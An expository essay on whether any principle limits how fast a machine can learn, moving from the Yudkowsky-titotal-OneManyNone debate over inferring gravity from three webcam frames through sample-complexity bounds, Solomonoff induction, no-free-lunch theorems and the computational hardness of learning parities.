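# Limits on How Fast a Machine Can Learn Something New

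## What it means to learn fast and to learn something new

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that get better at a task through data or practice. A spam filter improves as people mark messages as junk, and a chess program can improve by playing against itself. Since the 1960s, theorists have worked out how much data or computation such improvement takes in particular settings, and they have proved some limits. It is much less clear whether any general principle limits how fast a machine can learn, partly because people who argue about it mean different things by "fast" and "learn".

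In one such argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) describes an Earth full of geniuses that receives pictures from another universe, encoded in the flickering of stars at one bit per second. Each picture is 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one starts ten years later. By the third picture, physicists have worked out most of the other universe's mechanics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very wastefully. He claims that a superintelligence, meaning a mind far beyond any human one, "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. It takes three frames to show that the apple's speed changed, since two show only that it moved. Yudkowsky adds that the machine might still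 consider Newton's simpler theory more likely at that point.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in April 2023 that the frames do not contain the theory. Two apples falling side by side attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The apples therefore do not visibly drift together, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. A viewer who knows nothing of the Earth has simpler explanations, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. titotal also illustrated the essay with computer-generated images of an apple and some grass, made with software that does not include general relativity.

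### The case for a speed limit

Two weeks later, a computer scientist with the pen name OneManyNone, who had done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, published *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* on the forum LessWrong. OneManyNone grants that three frames hold enough information to settle the theory of gravity, but argues that a mind that started with no knowledge still could not extract it.

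Any body of data has what OneManyNone calls a maximum inference, which is everything that can be inferred from it given unlimited time. If someone says only that they have three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence, however great, can work out the sex of the third, because the statement gives no information about it.

A real machine reaches only part of that. OneManyNone gives the example of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The map contains the answer, and a program can find it by trying every route. But twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and with a couple of hundred cities the search would outlast the universe. Good solvers avoid trying every route and do far better on many real maps. Most computer scientists believe the hardest cases must take so long, but, as OneManyNone admits, nobody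 has proved it.

The move from there to physics rests on plausibility. OneManyNone reasons that discovering gravity must take some sequence of steps, so there is a smallest number of them. If a very clever learner skips a few, either it already had knowledge that let it skip them, or the number was not the smallest. That is valid, but it is close to true by definition, because every task that can be done has a smallest number of steps. The argument doesn't show that the number for gravity is large. OneManyNone concedes in a footnote that, with the right data, the work might grow only in proportion to the amount of data, which computer scientists would call easy.

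On this account, intelligence makes progress by storing abstractions, which are rules or concepts that apply to many cases. A child first multiplies by repeated addition, then memorises the one-digit table, then uses the table inside a procedure for longer numbers. With each stored abstraction, later inferences take little computation. Abstractions can even transfer between subjects. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, can identify images reasonably well with most of its network unchanged. Learning fast therefore depends on already knowing a lot, and a learner that starts with no knowledge needs a lot of data.

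OneManyNone argues that any leanings an engineer builds in from the start are knowledge too, and that something had to produce them. A network whose random starting values happened to equal those of a fully trained one would know everything the trained network knows without having learned anything. Luck on that scale does not happen, so the knowledge has to come from a designer, from evolution or from training. This is a good argument, but it limits only how fast a network can learn when it starts from nothing. OneManyNone also notes that engineers can copy a finished network at will, and the post gives no figure for how fast a network that already knows a lot can learn the next thing.

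### What the readers answered

Commenters on the post objected that it gave no numbers. One agreed that limits exist but expected them to be far above human speed. The commenter wrote that multiplication has limits too, yet nobody should bet on the whole of humanity in a multiplication contest against a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981. Yudkowsky had made the same point in the original story, noting that the power of a supernova is also limited but that a flameproof suit will not protect against it.

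Another reader asked what "slow" was being compared with, and OneManyNone immediately conceded that the word had no rigorous meaning in the post. The reader argued that if the comparison is with a toddler, who needs far fewer examples than a neural network, then evolution's head start looks small, since human DNA holds less than a gigabyte. Perhaps, the reader suggested, engineers could supply a gigabyte of useful built-in biases. OneManyNone first objected that turning DNA into a brain takes a great deal of machinery outside the DNA, but later largely accepted that a very short description of a human is possible.

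A third commenter raised the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing itself. The commenter wrote that in an afternoon it rediscovers some four hundred years of chess theory and becomes the strongest player in history, which seems neither slow nor narrow. Another reader replied that AlphaZero generates its own practice games in enormous numbers. The example is still consistent with a weaker version of the thesis, that a learner needs either a lot of good data or a lot of computation.

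Someone asked whether the machine, while it ponders its three frames, may play several million games of Go against itself to see if that helps. OneManyNone supposed so, and said that this would count as a lot of processing. But Yudkowsky allows a lot of processing, since the civilisation in his story gets ten years of thought per frame. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether to count the data a learner uses, which Yudkowsky limits, or the processing, which OneManyNone limits.

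### Some definitions

A *learner* is a procedure that takes data and returns an answer, usually a rule for predicting more data. For example, a learner might read a thermometer beside a pond each morning, check for ice, and return a rule for when the pond freezes.

A learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of answers it can represent. For example, a learner that considers only rules of the form "the pond freezes below *t* degrees Celsius", where *t* is a whole number from −8 to 7, has sixteen hypotheses. A learner is a *fixed model* if its hypothesis class is complete before learning starts, so that learning only selects from it.

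The *prior*, or inductive bias, is what the learner favours before it sees any data. One pond-watcher might give each of the sixteen rules a probability of 1/16. Another, whose builder knows about fresh water, might give *t* = 0 a probability of 1/2 and divide the rest among the other fifteen.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. "Is *t* at least 0?" is such a question for the even-handed learner, because it splits the sixteen rules into two groups of eight. Four such questions single out one rule, since log₂ 16 = 4. In general, identifying a hypothesis of prior probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a learner needs less data when its prior gives the true hypothesis a high probability and more when it gives it a low one. The learner that leans towards *t* = 0 needs only one bit if the pond is fresh.

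Yudkowsky accepts that a single bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose every hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no to the next question, and those that predict yes have total probability *p*. A yes has probability *p* and eliminates the hypotheses that predicted no, which have total probability 1 − *p*. A no has probability 1 − *p* and eliminates those that predicted yes. The expected loss is therefore *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. An unlikely answer may still eliminate nearly all of the remaining probability.

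*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million zeros have very low complexity because one line of code prints them. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the record of a million coin tosses will reproduce it, so its complexity is about a million bits. Solomonoff induction, the ideal against which Yudkowsky measures humanity, treats every program as a hypothesis and gives a program of *n* bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. No physical computer can carry it out, because it requires infinite computing power.

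Solomonoff's learner already has general relativity, and every other theory that a program can express, among its hypotheses before it sees the first frame of the apple. The frames only change how much weight each hypothesis gets. titotal disputes the harder claim, that the machine would rank the right theory near the top. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders guess that the equations of general relativity would fill only a few thousand bits of code, while a photograph holds millions. But a program that predicts the photograph must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and those descriptions are far longer than the equations. Much of the photograph is also redundant, and in titotal's example, frame 2,001 adds almost no information to the first 2,000.

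### Four ways to measure speed

A claim that one learner is faster than another needs a unit. One option is the number of *examples*, such as frames, games or sentences, that the learner sees before it reaches a given skill. A learner that needs few examples has high sample efficiency. Another is the total number of *operations*, such as additions and multiplications, however many machines share them. A third is the number of *steps in sequence*, which is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra machines do not shorten that chain. Speed can also be measured in *seconds or joules*, which depend on the hardware too.

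These can differ by large factors. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives figures from the time of Nvidia's H100 chip. The chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large language model of the day needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² to produce one token, a word or piece of a word, so the chip had enough operations for at least a thousand tokens a second. The model wrote about fifty, because each token depends on all the earlier ones and the spare capacity was much easier to use on other people's requests. The essay estimates that the human brain also performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but uses 20 watts to the chip's 700. If that estimate holds, the brain gets 35 times as much computation from each joule.

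None of this means that a machine must take as long as a human to learn. Gwern points out in *llms can be faster* that no law of nature requires a machine of human ability to think at human speed. AlphaZero learns quickly in clock time but needs many games, while a toddler takes longer but needs fewer examples. The claim that either is "the faster learner" can't be tested unless it specifies a unit, such as hours or games.

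### Three things "new" can mean

Something new can be *a fact from outside* the learner, like the sex of the third sibling. Thinking cannot replace the missing data, so this kind of learning is limited by how much information each observation can carry.

Sometimes a machine gains *a consequence of what it already had*. A map already determines the shortest route, and the rules of chess already determine which positions are won. In the sense of the sibling example, there is nothing left to learn, but working out the answer may still take enormous computation. Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls the extreme case computational irreducibility, where even someone who has the exact rules of a system may have to follow them step by step to see what it does. A related notion, logical depth, measures how long it takes to compute an object from its shortest descriptions. In these cases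 the limit is computation, so more data may not help.

Sometimes a learner gains *an idea it could not previously express*. Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's prediction, and nineteenth-century astronomers attributed this to an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Newton's theory could express that new hypothesis, but not Einstein's later explanation, curved spacetime. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that a system that learns by compressing data would have proposed something like Vulcan, because Newton's errors were too small to lead it to a different kind of explanation. Data is not always enough to choose between frameworks, either. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether, the supposed medium of light, and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, while Einstein's special relativity of 1905 dropped the ether. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive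 Science*, the two theories at first explained the known experiments about equally well.

Whether an idea is inexpressible depends on the learner. If somebody salts the pond, its freezing point depends on the salt, and no value of *t* can express that. More temperature readings will not help until something enlarges the learner's class of hypotheses. Solomonoff's learner does not have this problem with any computable theory, since its class contains them all. Large neural networks fall between these two cases. They can represent a vast range of functions, but training may fail in practice to find an idea that the network can represent in principle. The three cases therefore need separate treatment. In particular, a theorem about selecting from a fixed class does not automatically apply to a machine that changes its class, though changing the class has drawbacks of its own.

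Researchers have started to test machines on the third case. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes some early attempts. One researcher trained a language model only on material from before 1900 and gave it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the quantum idea, but the model mostly imitated the prose of the period. Another model, with a training cutoff of 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, a sign that later text had leaked into its training. In a different experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues showed a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity,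 and it produced a different wrong law for each. Newton's law is a short formula and the data was plentiful, so the model's failure to select it tells us little about inexpressible ideas.

张 also reports a case that is harder to classify. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The disproof follows from existing axioms, so it counts as a consequence, and the system drew on ideas already in the literature. But Mullainathan calls it real conceptual progress because the system introduced small abstractions of its own.

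## How many examples are needed when the possible answers are fixed

Learning theory's firmest results are for fixed models, whose possible answers are all set before any data arrives. Theorists can say how many examples such a model needs to learn a task, and some of their lower limits on that number hold for every algorithm.

### Counting the answers

Suppose *M* answers are equally likely and each observation carries at most *C* bits. After *n* observations, the learner has one of at most 2^(*nC*) possible records of what it observed. To be right every time, it needs a different record for each answer, so *n* must be at least log₂(*M*)/*C*. For example, identifying one of a million answers takes at least 20 yes-or-no observations.

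Real observations contain errors, and a learner may be content to be right most of the time. Fano's inequality covers this case. For equally likely answers, *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives the chance of a wrong answer as at least 1 − (*I* + 1)/log₂ *M*. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits that the learner's final answer reveals about the true one, and it cannot exceed *nC*. If a witness answers yes-or-no questions but gets 11 percent of them wrong at random, each answer carries only half a bit. Picking out one of a million suspects with at most a 10 percent chance of error then takes at least 34 questions.

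Processing the observations can't raise *I* above the information they contain, so the bound applies even to a learner with infinite computing power. The third-sibling example is a special case of this bound. The bound doesn't guarantee that 34 questions are enough, or that anyone could do the computation.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Counting answers gives no useful limit when the hypothesis class is infinite. If the pond's freezing point *t* can be any real number, log₂ *M* is infinite, yet a modest number of mornings is enough to find a good rule. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning handles this by relaxing the goal. The learner gets random examples with correct labels and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of fresh examples from the same source. The δ allows for an unlucky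 sample, and the ε allows for cases too rare to show up in it. The guarantee must hold for every source of examples and every true rule in the class.

The size of the class is measured by its *VC dimension*, *d*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The pond rules can label a single temperature either "freezes" or "doesn't freeze". But given two temperatures, no rule labels the warmer one "freezes" and the colder one "doesn't freeze", so *d* = 1. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, *d* = 3, because lines can label the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways but can't label any four points in all sixteen.

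The number of examples needed is of order (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε. Theorists proved in the 1980s that no algorithm can succeed with fewer in general, but their best methods were only guaranteed to work with more examples, by a logarithmic factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed that factor with an algorithm that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and predicts by majority vote.

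No algorithm can do better because the counting bound applies here too. The proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) starts from *d* + 1 points that the class can label in every way. One point gets probability 1 − 4ε, and the other *d* points share the remaining 4ε equally. The labels of these rare points can be any *d* bits. Most examples land on the common point and reveal nothing about the rare ones, so the average example carries at most 4ε bits. To keep its error below ε, the learner must label about three quarters of the rare points correctly. It can only guess the labels of points it has not seen, and it gets half of those right, so it must have seen about half of the rare points. That takes roughly *d*/(8ε) examples.

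The log(1/δ) part comes from the chance of drawing an unlucky set of examples. Suppose two rules disagree only in a region with probability slightly above ε. The chance that *m* examples all miss the region is about (1 − ε)ᵐ, which doesn't fall below δ until *m* reaches about ln(1/δ)/ε.

All this assumes that the class contains the true rule. If it doesn't, as with the salted pond, the learner can only aim to get within ε of the best rule in the class, and the number of examples needed generally rises to order (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is a hundred times as many. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, found that the increase is often much smaller when the same case always has the same label. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most *K* cases, then for a fixed *d* the number grows roughly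 as the cube root of *K*, divided by ε. Their method works partly by memorising the examples.

### Finding a cut-off

Suppose a cut-off lies between 0 and 1, and a learner sees random numbers spread evenly over that range, each labelled "below" or "above" the cut-off. The learner's guess is the smallest number labelled "above". This guess is off by more than 0.01 only if no example fell in the stretch of length 0.01 just above the cut-off. One example misses that stretch with probability 0.99, so *m* examples all miss it with probability 0.99ᵐ, which first drops below 5 percent at *m* = 299. Locating the cut-off to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence therefore takes about 300 random examples.

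If the learner can choose the numbers, it asks about 0.5, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. After seven questions, the remaining stretch is 1/128 of the line, less than 1 percent, and there is no longer a 5 percent chance of failure. The counting bound shows that seven is the minimum, since identifying the right hundredth of the line takes at least log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 yes-or-no answers.

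A learner that reports the middle of the remaining gap needs slightly fewer random examples (about 150) or questions (six). But the figure of 150 assumes evenly spread examples. If the guarantee must hold for every source of examples, one of the lower bounds that Hanneke quotes, (1 − ε)/ε × ln(1/δ), is 297 examples.

Most random examples are wasted because they land where the learner can already infer the label. After 299 of them, the part of the line where the cut-off could still be averages less than 1 percent of the total, so the next example has less than a 1 percent chance of adding any information. A well-chosen question always yields a full bit. The difference grows with the precision required. Locating the cut-off to within one part in a million takes about three million random examples but only twenty well-chosen questions.

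Theorists call the second kind of learner *active* and the first *passive*. In Hanneke (2011), *Activized Learning*, the teacher who answers the questions may be a person, a computer simulation or, when the questions are experiments, nature. A bound of order 1/ε for passive learners therefore doesn't apply to a machine that can run experiments or set up its own practice, but the counting bound still does.

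The saving isn't always so large. According to *Active Learning* (2020), an active learner in two or more dimensions may still need about 1/ε questions in the worst case. For example, suppose a hundred points lie around a circle and an unknown line cuts off one of them, or none. Asking about a point rules out only that point, so the search may take a hundred questions in any order. However, according to Hanneke, for any class of finite VC dimension and any fixed source of examples, some active learner eventually beats any given passive one on every non-trivial rule. This assumes that the active learner only has to find a good rule, not also confirm that it is good.

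Errors in the answers cause more trouble, because a single wrong answer sends a plain binary search permanently into the wrong half. Asking each question several times corrects occasional errors, but sometimes the answers near the cut-off are close to coin tosses. Telling a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε from one with probability ½ − ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, and asking better questions does not reduce that number. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the exponential saving is therefore not available in general, but is available if the learner may decline to answer in such cases.

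### Learning any pattern a program can produce

Solomonoff's learner is also a fixed model, and its hypotheses include every program. That class has infinite VC dimension, so the PAC bound gives no guarantee for it. The learner has a different guarantee, which holds because it gives shorter programs more weight.

The learner predicts a sequence one bit at a time. Its error at each step is the squared difference between the probability it gives the next bit and the true probability. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* restates Solomonoff's theorem that the expected total of these errors is at most (ln 2)/2 × *K*, plus a constant that depends on the programming language. Here *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true source, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The source may involve chance. If it has a 1,000-bit program, the expected total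 is at most about 347 plus the constant, even if the sequence never ends.

The reason so few errors are possible is easiest to see when the source involves no chance. The true program starts with a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the total weight. Whenever the learner gives the actual next bit a probability below one half, programs with more than half the weight have predicted wrongly. They drop out, and the true program's share more than doubles. That share can double only 1,000 times before it reaches 1, so the learner can favour the wrong bit at most 1,000 times. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares the bound to the number of bits a teacher would need to tell the learner the truth.

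The argument also works for other priors. If the true hypothesis starts with weight *w*, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a corresponding bound of ln(1/*w*). A hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the evidence. The ln(1/*w*) bound is for a learner that averages over all its hypotheses. For a learner that follows only the most probable one, Legg and colleagues give a bound of 21/*w*. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the first bound is about 14 and the second is 21 million.

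The theorem limits how many errors the learner makes but not when it makes them. A source could print zeros for a million years and then switch to something else, and the learner would make most of its errors after the switch.

No machine can carry out the method. It would have to determine which programs go on to print the observed bits, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify programs that never stop. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a more direct argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that runs the predictor at each step and prints a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, so a universal learner would have to eventually learn to predict it,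 but this predictor never does. A computer can produce approximations that converge on Solomonoff's probabilities, but nobody can tell along the way how close they are.

In this construction, the program that defeats a predictor is only slightly longer than the predictor itself. Legg and colleagues conclude that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of about *n* or more, even with unlimited data and computing time. A short program therefore cannot learn every sequence, although the sequences that defeat it may never turn up in practice.

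### The no-free-lunch theorem

Each of these guarantees starts from a class or a prior. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that a learner needs one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of a learner who guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier mornings. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. If all the histories are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average.

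Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland give a larger example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0, so a learner with no preference among the functions has learned nothing about the value at 0. Most people would guess that the function turns 0 into 0, but *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9, keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits the observations and turns 0 into 9.

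The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the chance of oatmeal each morning is then 50%, whatever happened on earlier mornings.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the standard datasets they tried to well below their original size. This would be practically impossible if the labels were random, because at most about one string of bits in a million can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself. The team also rearranged tables of data about flight delays and web page clicks as images and used them to train networks designed for images. The networks still learned rules that provably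 carried over to new cases, although the tables had no spatial structure.

A preference for simple rules can support a guarantee even when the class of rules is infinite. In a bound that Goldblum and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule's error on fresh examples exceeds its error on *n* training examples by at most the square root of (*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*), where *K* is roughly the length of the rule in bits. For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, that is about 6 percentage points. The rule may still have a high error on fresh examples, but its training error will then be high too.

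This reply depends on a fact about the world, and past experience cannot prove that the fact will continue to hold. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the theorem to the learning of priors as well. If every series of problems is equally likely, the problems solved so far give no information about the next one. They also imagine creatures that each compute some function and survive each day only if they answer that day's question correctly. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, so evolution can strengthen a useful bias only if the starting population already has one.

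### What three frames could settle

Counting raw bits does not refute Yudkowsky's claim about the webcam. Three frames the size of the story's pictures hold about 12.6 million bits. If general relativity takes only a few thousand bits to describe, as Yudkowsky's defenders guess, the counting bound would allow a learner to single it out from a small part of one frame.

The mutual information in Fano's inequality includes only the bits that help identify the answer. At thirty frames a second, an apple that starts from rest falls about 5 millimetres between the first frame and the second, and about 16 between the second and the third. If a pixel covers a millimetre, those positions give the apple's acceleration to within perhaps 20 percent, which is only a few bits of information.

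The frames can't show that gravity weakens with distance, because over a fall of 2 centimetres it changes by less than one part in a hundred million. They also can't distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's. At the Earth's surface, the corrections from general relativity are around one part in a billion, so the apple's predicted positions under the two theories are within an atom's width of each other, while a pixel covers about ten million atoms.

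When two hypotheses predict the same frames, seeing those frames doesn't change the ratio of their weights. If the shortest program for general relativity is 500 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, Solomonoff's learner gives general relativity 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times as much weight as Newton's theory, both before the first frame and after the third, so its preference between the two comes entirely from the prior. titotal also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the machine might guess general relativity from the first frame. A single frame shows no motion, so that guess would depend even more on the prior.

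The prior depends on the programming language. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so the choice of language hardly matters over an endless sequence. Over a short sequence, as Sterkenburg stresses, the choice can make any amount of difference. In a language with curved geometry built in, general relativity might be shorter than Newton's theory. Solomonoff's error bound does not help much either. If the shortest program for the whole scene runs to millions of bits, the bound allows millions of wrong predictions, which could easily include every prediction in the first three frames.

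A machine that already had access to human knowledge could have a much better prior. Ebtekar and colleagues measure the complexity of a hypothesis relative to everything the learner can look up. With a physics library on its disk, a machine might need only a few dozen bits to pick out general relativity, and it could well propose the theory at the first frame. Almost all the evidence for the theory would then have come from the observations behind the library's books, and the apple would add next to nothing.

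## Why enough data is not enough: the computation learning takes

Bounds on the number of examples do not limit how long a learner can spend processing them. That time matters because the data can determine an answer that no practical amount of computation will find. The standard example in learning theory is *parity learning*.

A wall has 100 switches and one lamp. Some switches work and the rest do nothing. The lamp is on whenever an odd number of the working switches are up. A learner sees random settings of the switches and whether the lamp is on for each, and must find out which switches work.

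There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Each observation carries at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 100 observations. Slightly more are nearly always enough. After 110 random observations, the chance that more than one subset still fits is below one in a thousand. But a machine that tried 10¹⁵ subsets a second would need 40 million years to try them all.

Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, does it in about a million steps. The learner adds two observations by writing down a new setting in which a switch is up if it was up in exactly one of them. In that setting the lamp must be on if it was on in exactly one of the two, because switches that were up both times cancel out. The learner picks an observation with the first switch up and adds it to every other observation with that switch up, which leaves the first switch down in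 all the others. It then does the same for each remaining switch. In the end each observation it keeps has a single switch up, and the lamp is on if that switch works. With *n* switches this takes about *n*³ steps, since for each switch the learner changes up to about *n* observations with *n* entries each.

### When some labels are wrong

Suppose the lamp is recorded wrongly at random 11 percent of the time. Each observation then carries half a bit, like the answers of the unreliable witness, so a few hundred observations are still enough to settle the question. But Gaussian elimination fails, because each final equation is a sum of about 50 original observations. If each record is wrong with probability η, the sum of *k* records is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵏ. With η = 0.11 and *k* = 50, that is 50.0002 percent, practically the same as a coin toss.

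One remedy is to draw a batch of 100 observations, solve the equations as if all of them were right, and test the answer on the remaining observations. About one batch in 115,000 has no errors, so a laptop could finish in minutes. With 1,000 switches, the chance of an error-free batch falls to about one in 4 × 10⁵⁰.

*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) gives a method that adds far fewer observations together. For 100 switches, a version of it might start with several million observations and sort them into about a million groups by the positions of the first 20 switches. Two observations in the same group agree on those 20 switches, so adding them puts all 20 down at once. Three more rounds put down the next 60. Each remaining observation is a sum of only 16 originals and is right about 50.9 percent of the time.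 It involves only the last 20 switches, which have about a million possible subsets, and about 80,000 such observations are enough to identify the true one. The learner then repeats the process for the other switches.

For *n* switches, the time and the number of examples both grow as 2 to the power of a multiple of *n*/log *n*, which is only slightly better than exponential. The method uses millions of observations even though a few hundred contain the answer. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes a later version by Vadim Lyubashevsky that needs only slightly more than *n* examples, about *n*^(1+γ) for any small γ. It makes up for the shortage by combining the examples it has, but this raises the exponent of its running time to a multiple of *n*/log log *n*.

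Many theorists assume that no algorithm can learn noisy parities in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), for example, uses this assumption to prove that another learning task is hard. The evidence for the assumption is fairly thin. According to *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026), the theorems that connect noisy parity to other hard problems don't rule out an algorithm that takes quasipolynomial time, such as *n*^(log *n*), which would be far faster than the known algorithms.

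### Learners that see only averages

Many learning methods use only averages over large numbers of examples and never combine individual examples. Michael Kearns's *statistical query* model describes such a learner. The learner can query how often any property holds, such as "switch 3 is up and the lamp is on", and it gets an answer accurate to within, say, 0.001.

A learner of this kind can't learn parities, even if every label is right. Two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all settings, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of a property's correlations with all 2¹⁰⁰ parity rules therefore add up to at most 1, so at most a million rules can have a correlation above 0.001 with it. If the true rule is any of the others, the learner may get the same answer as it would for a lamp that switches on at random. Each such answer eliminates at most a million rules, so the learner may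 need about 10²⁴ questions. This proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

Gaussian elimination avoids the limit because it works on individual examples. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman showed that a learner can sometimes avoid it even when the labels are noisy. If only the first (log *n*)(log log *n*) switches can matter, their algorithm learns in polynomial time, which is provably impossible for a statistical query learner.

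Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect its average error on a batch of examples, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. This is close to learning from statistical queries, so a parity over many bits should be infeasible to learn this way. Parities that involve only *k* of the *n* bits are easier. With 100 switches, there are 161,700 possible subsets if three work and 17 trillion if ten work, although the counting bound for ten is only 44 observations.

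Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained a variety of neural networks on such sparse parities. The networks learned them, and on small problems this took around *n*^O(*k*) steps, where the exponent grows in proportion to *k*. The error rate stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues show mathematically that the networks make gradual progress during the flat period rather than trying weights at random. The average gradient is slightly different for the weights attached to the bits that matter, so training amplifies those weights long before the error improves. A flat learning curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped learning. Even with this hidden progress, the total number of steps is still close to the statistical query limit.

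### Learners with too little memory

Gaussian elimination has to store its observations, which takes about *n*² bits, or some 10,000 bits for 100 switches. A learner could use little more than *n* bits by keeping one candidate subset in memory, checking it against each new observation and moving to the next candidate when it fails. Ruling out a wrong candidate takes about two observations on average, so this learner would need about 2¹⁰⁰ observations.

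Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any algorithm that learns parities with less than *n*²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with *n*, no matter how long it computes between examples. Nobody had previously proved a limit of this kind for any learning problem, even for learners with enough memory to store only a few examples.

Raz's result applies to a learner that sees each example once. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) extends it to learners that go through the same examples any fixed number of times. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) shows that noise increases the memory required, to order *n*²/ε if the labels are right with probability ½ + ε.

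A network that learns from a stream of data and keeps only its weights is a learner of this kind. But a large network's weights hold many billions of bits, so Raz's threshold exceeds its memory only for parities over hundreds of thousands of bits or more. The theorem also has a practical use in cryptography. Raz describes an encryption scheme with an *n*-bit key that is secure against any attacker with less than *n*²/25 bits of memory. By that formula, the memory limit for a million-bit key (125 kilobytes) is 5 gigabytes.

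### Why secure encryption implies rules that nobody can learn

The limits on averages and memory apply only to learners that are restricted in a particular way. Cryptography gives a limit that applies to every efficient learner, as long as the cryptography is secure.

Suppose a machine has to learn to predict the first bit of each input's encryption under a secret 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so somewhat more than 128 inputs labelled with that bit are normally enough to identify the right one. But if the encryption method is secure, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing. If one could predict new labels with 51 percent accuracy after studying a manageable number of examples, an attacker could give it labels of unknown origin and check its predictions. It would be right 51 percent of the time if the labels came from the encryption, and half the time if they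 came from coin tosses. The attacker could therefore tell the encryption from random noise, and cryptographers would consider the encryption method broken.

This covers learners that represent their answers in any form, including neural networks. It also covers learners that choose their own questions, because good encryption must withstand attackers who choose the inputs. Choosing questions can greatly reduce the number of examples needed in other problems, but it doesn't do so here.

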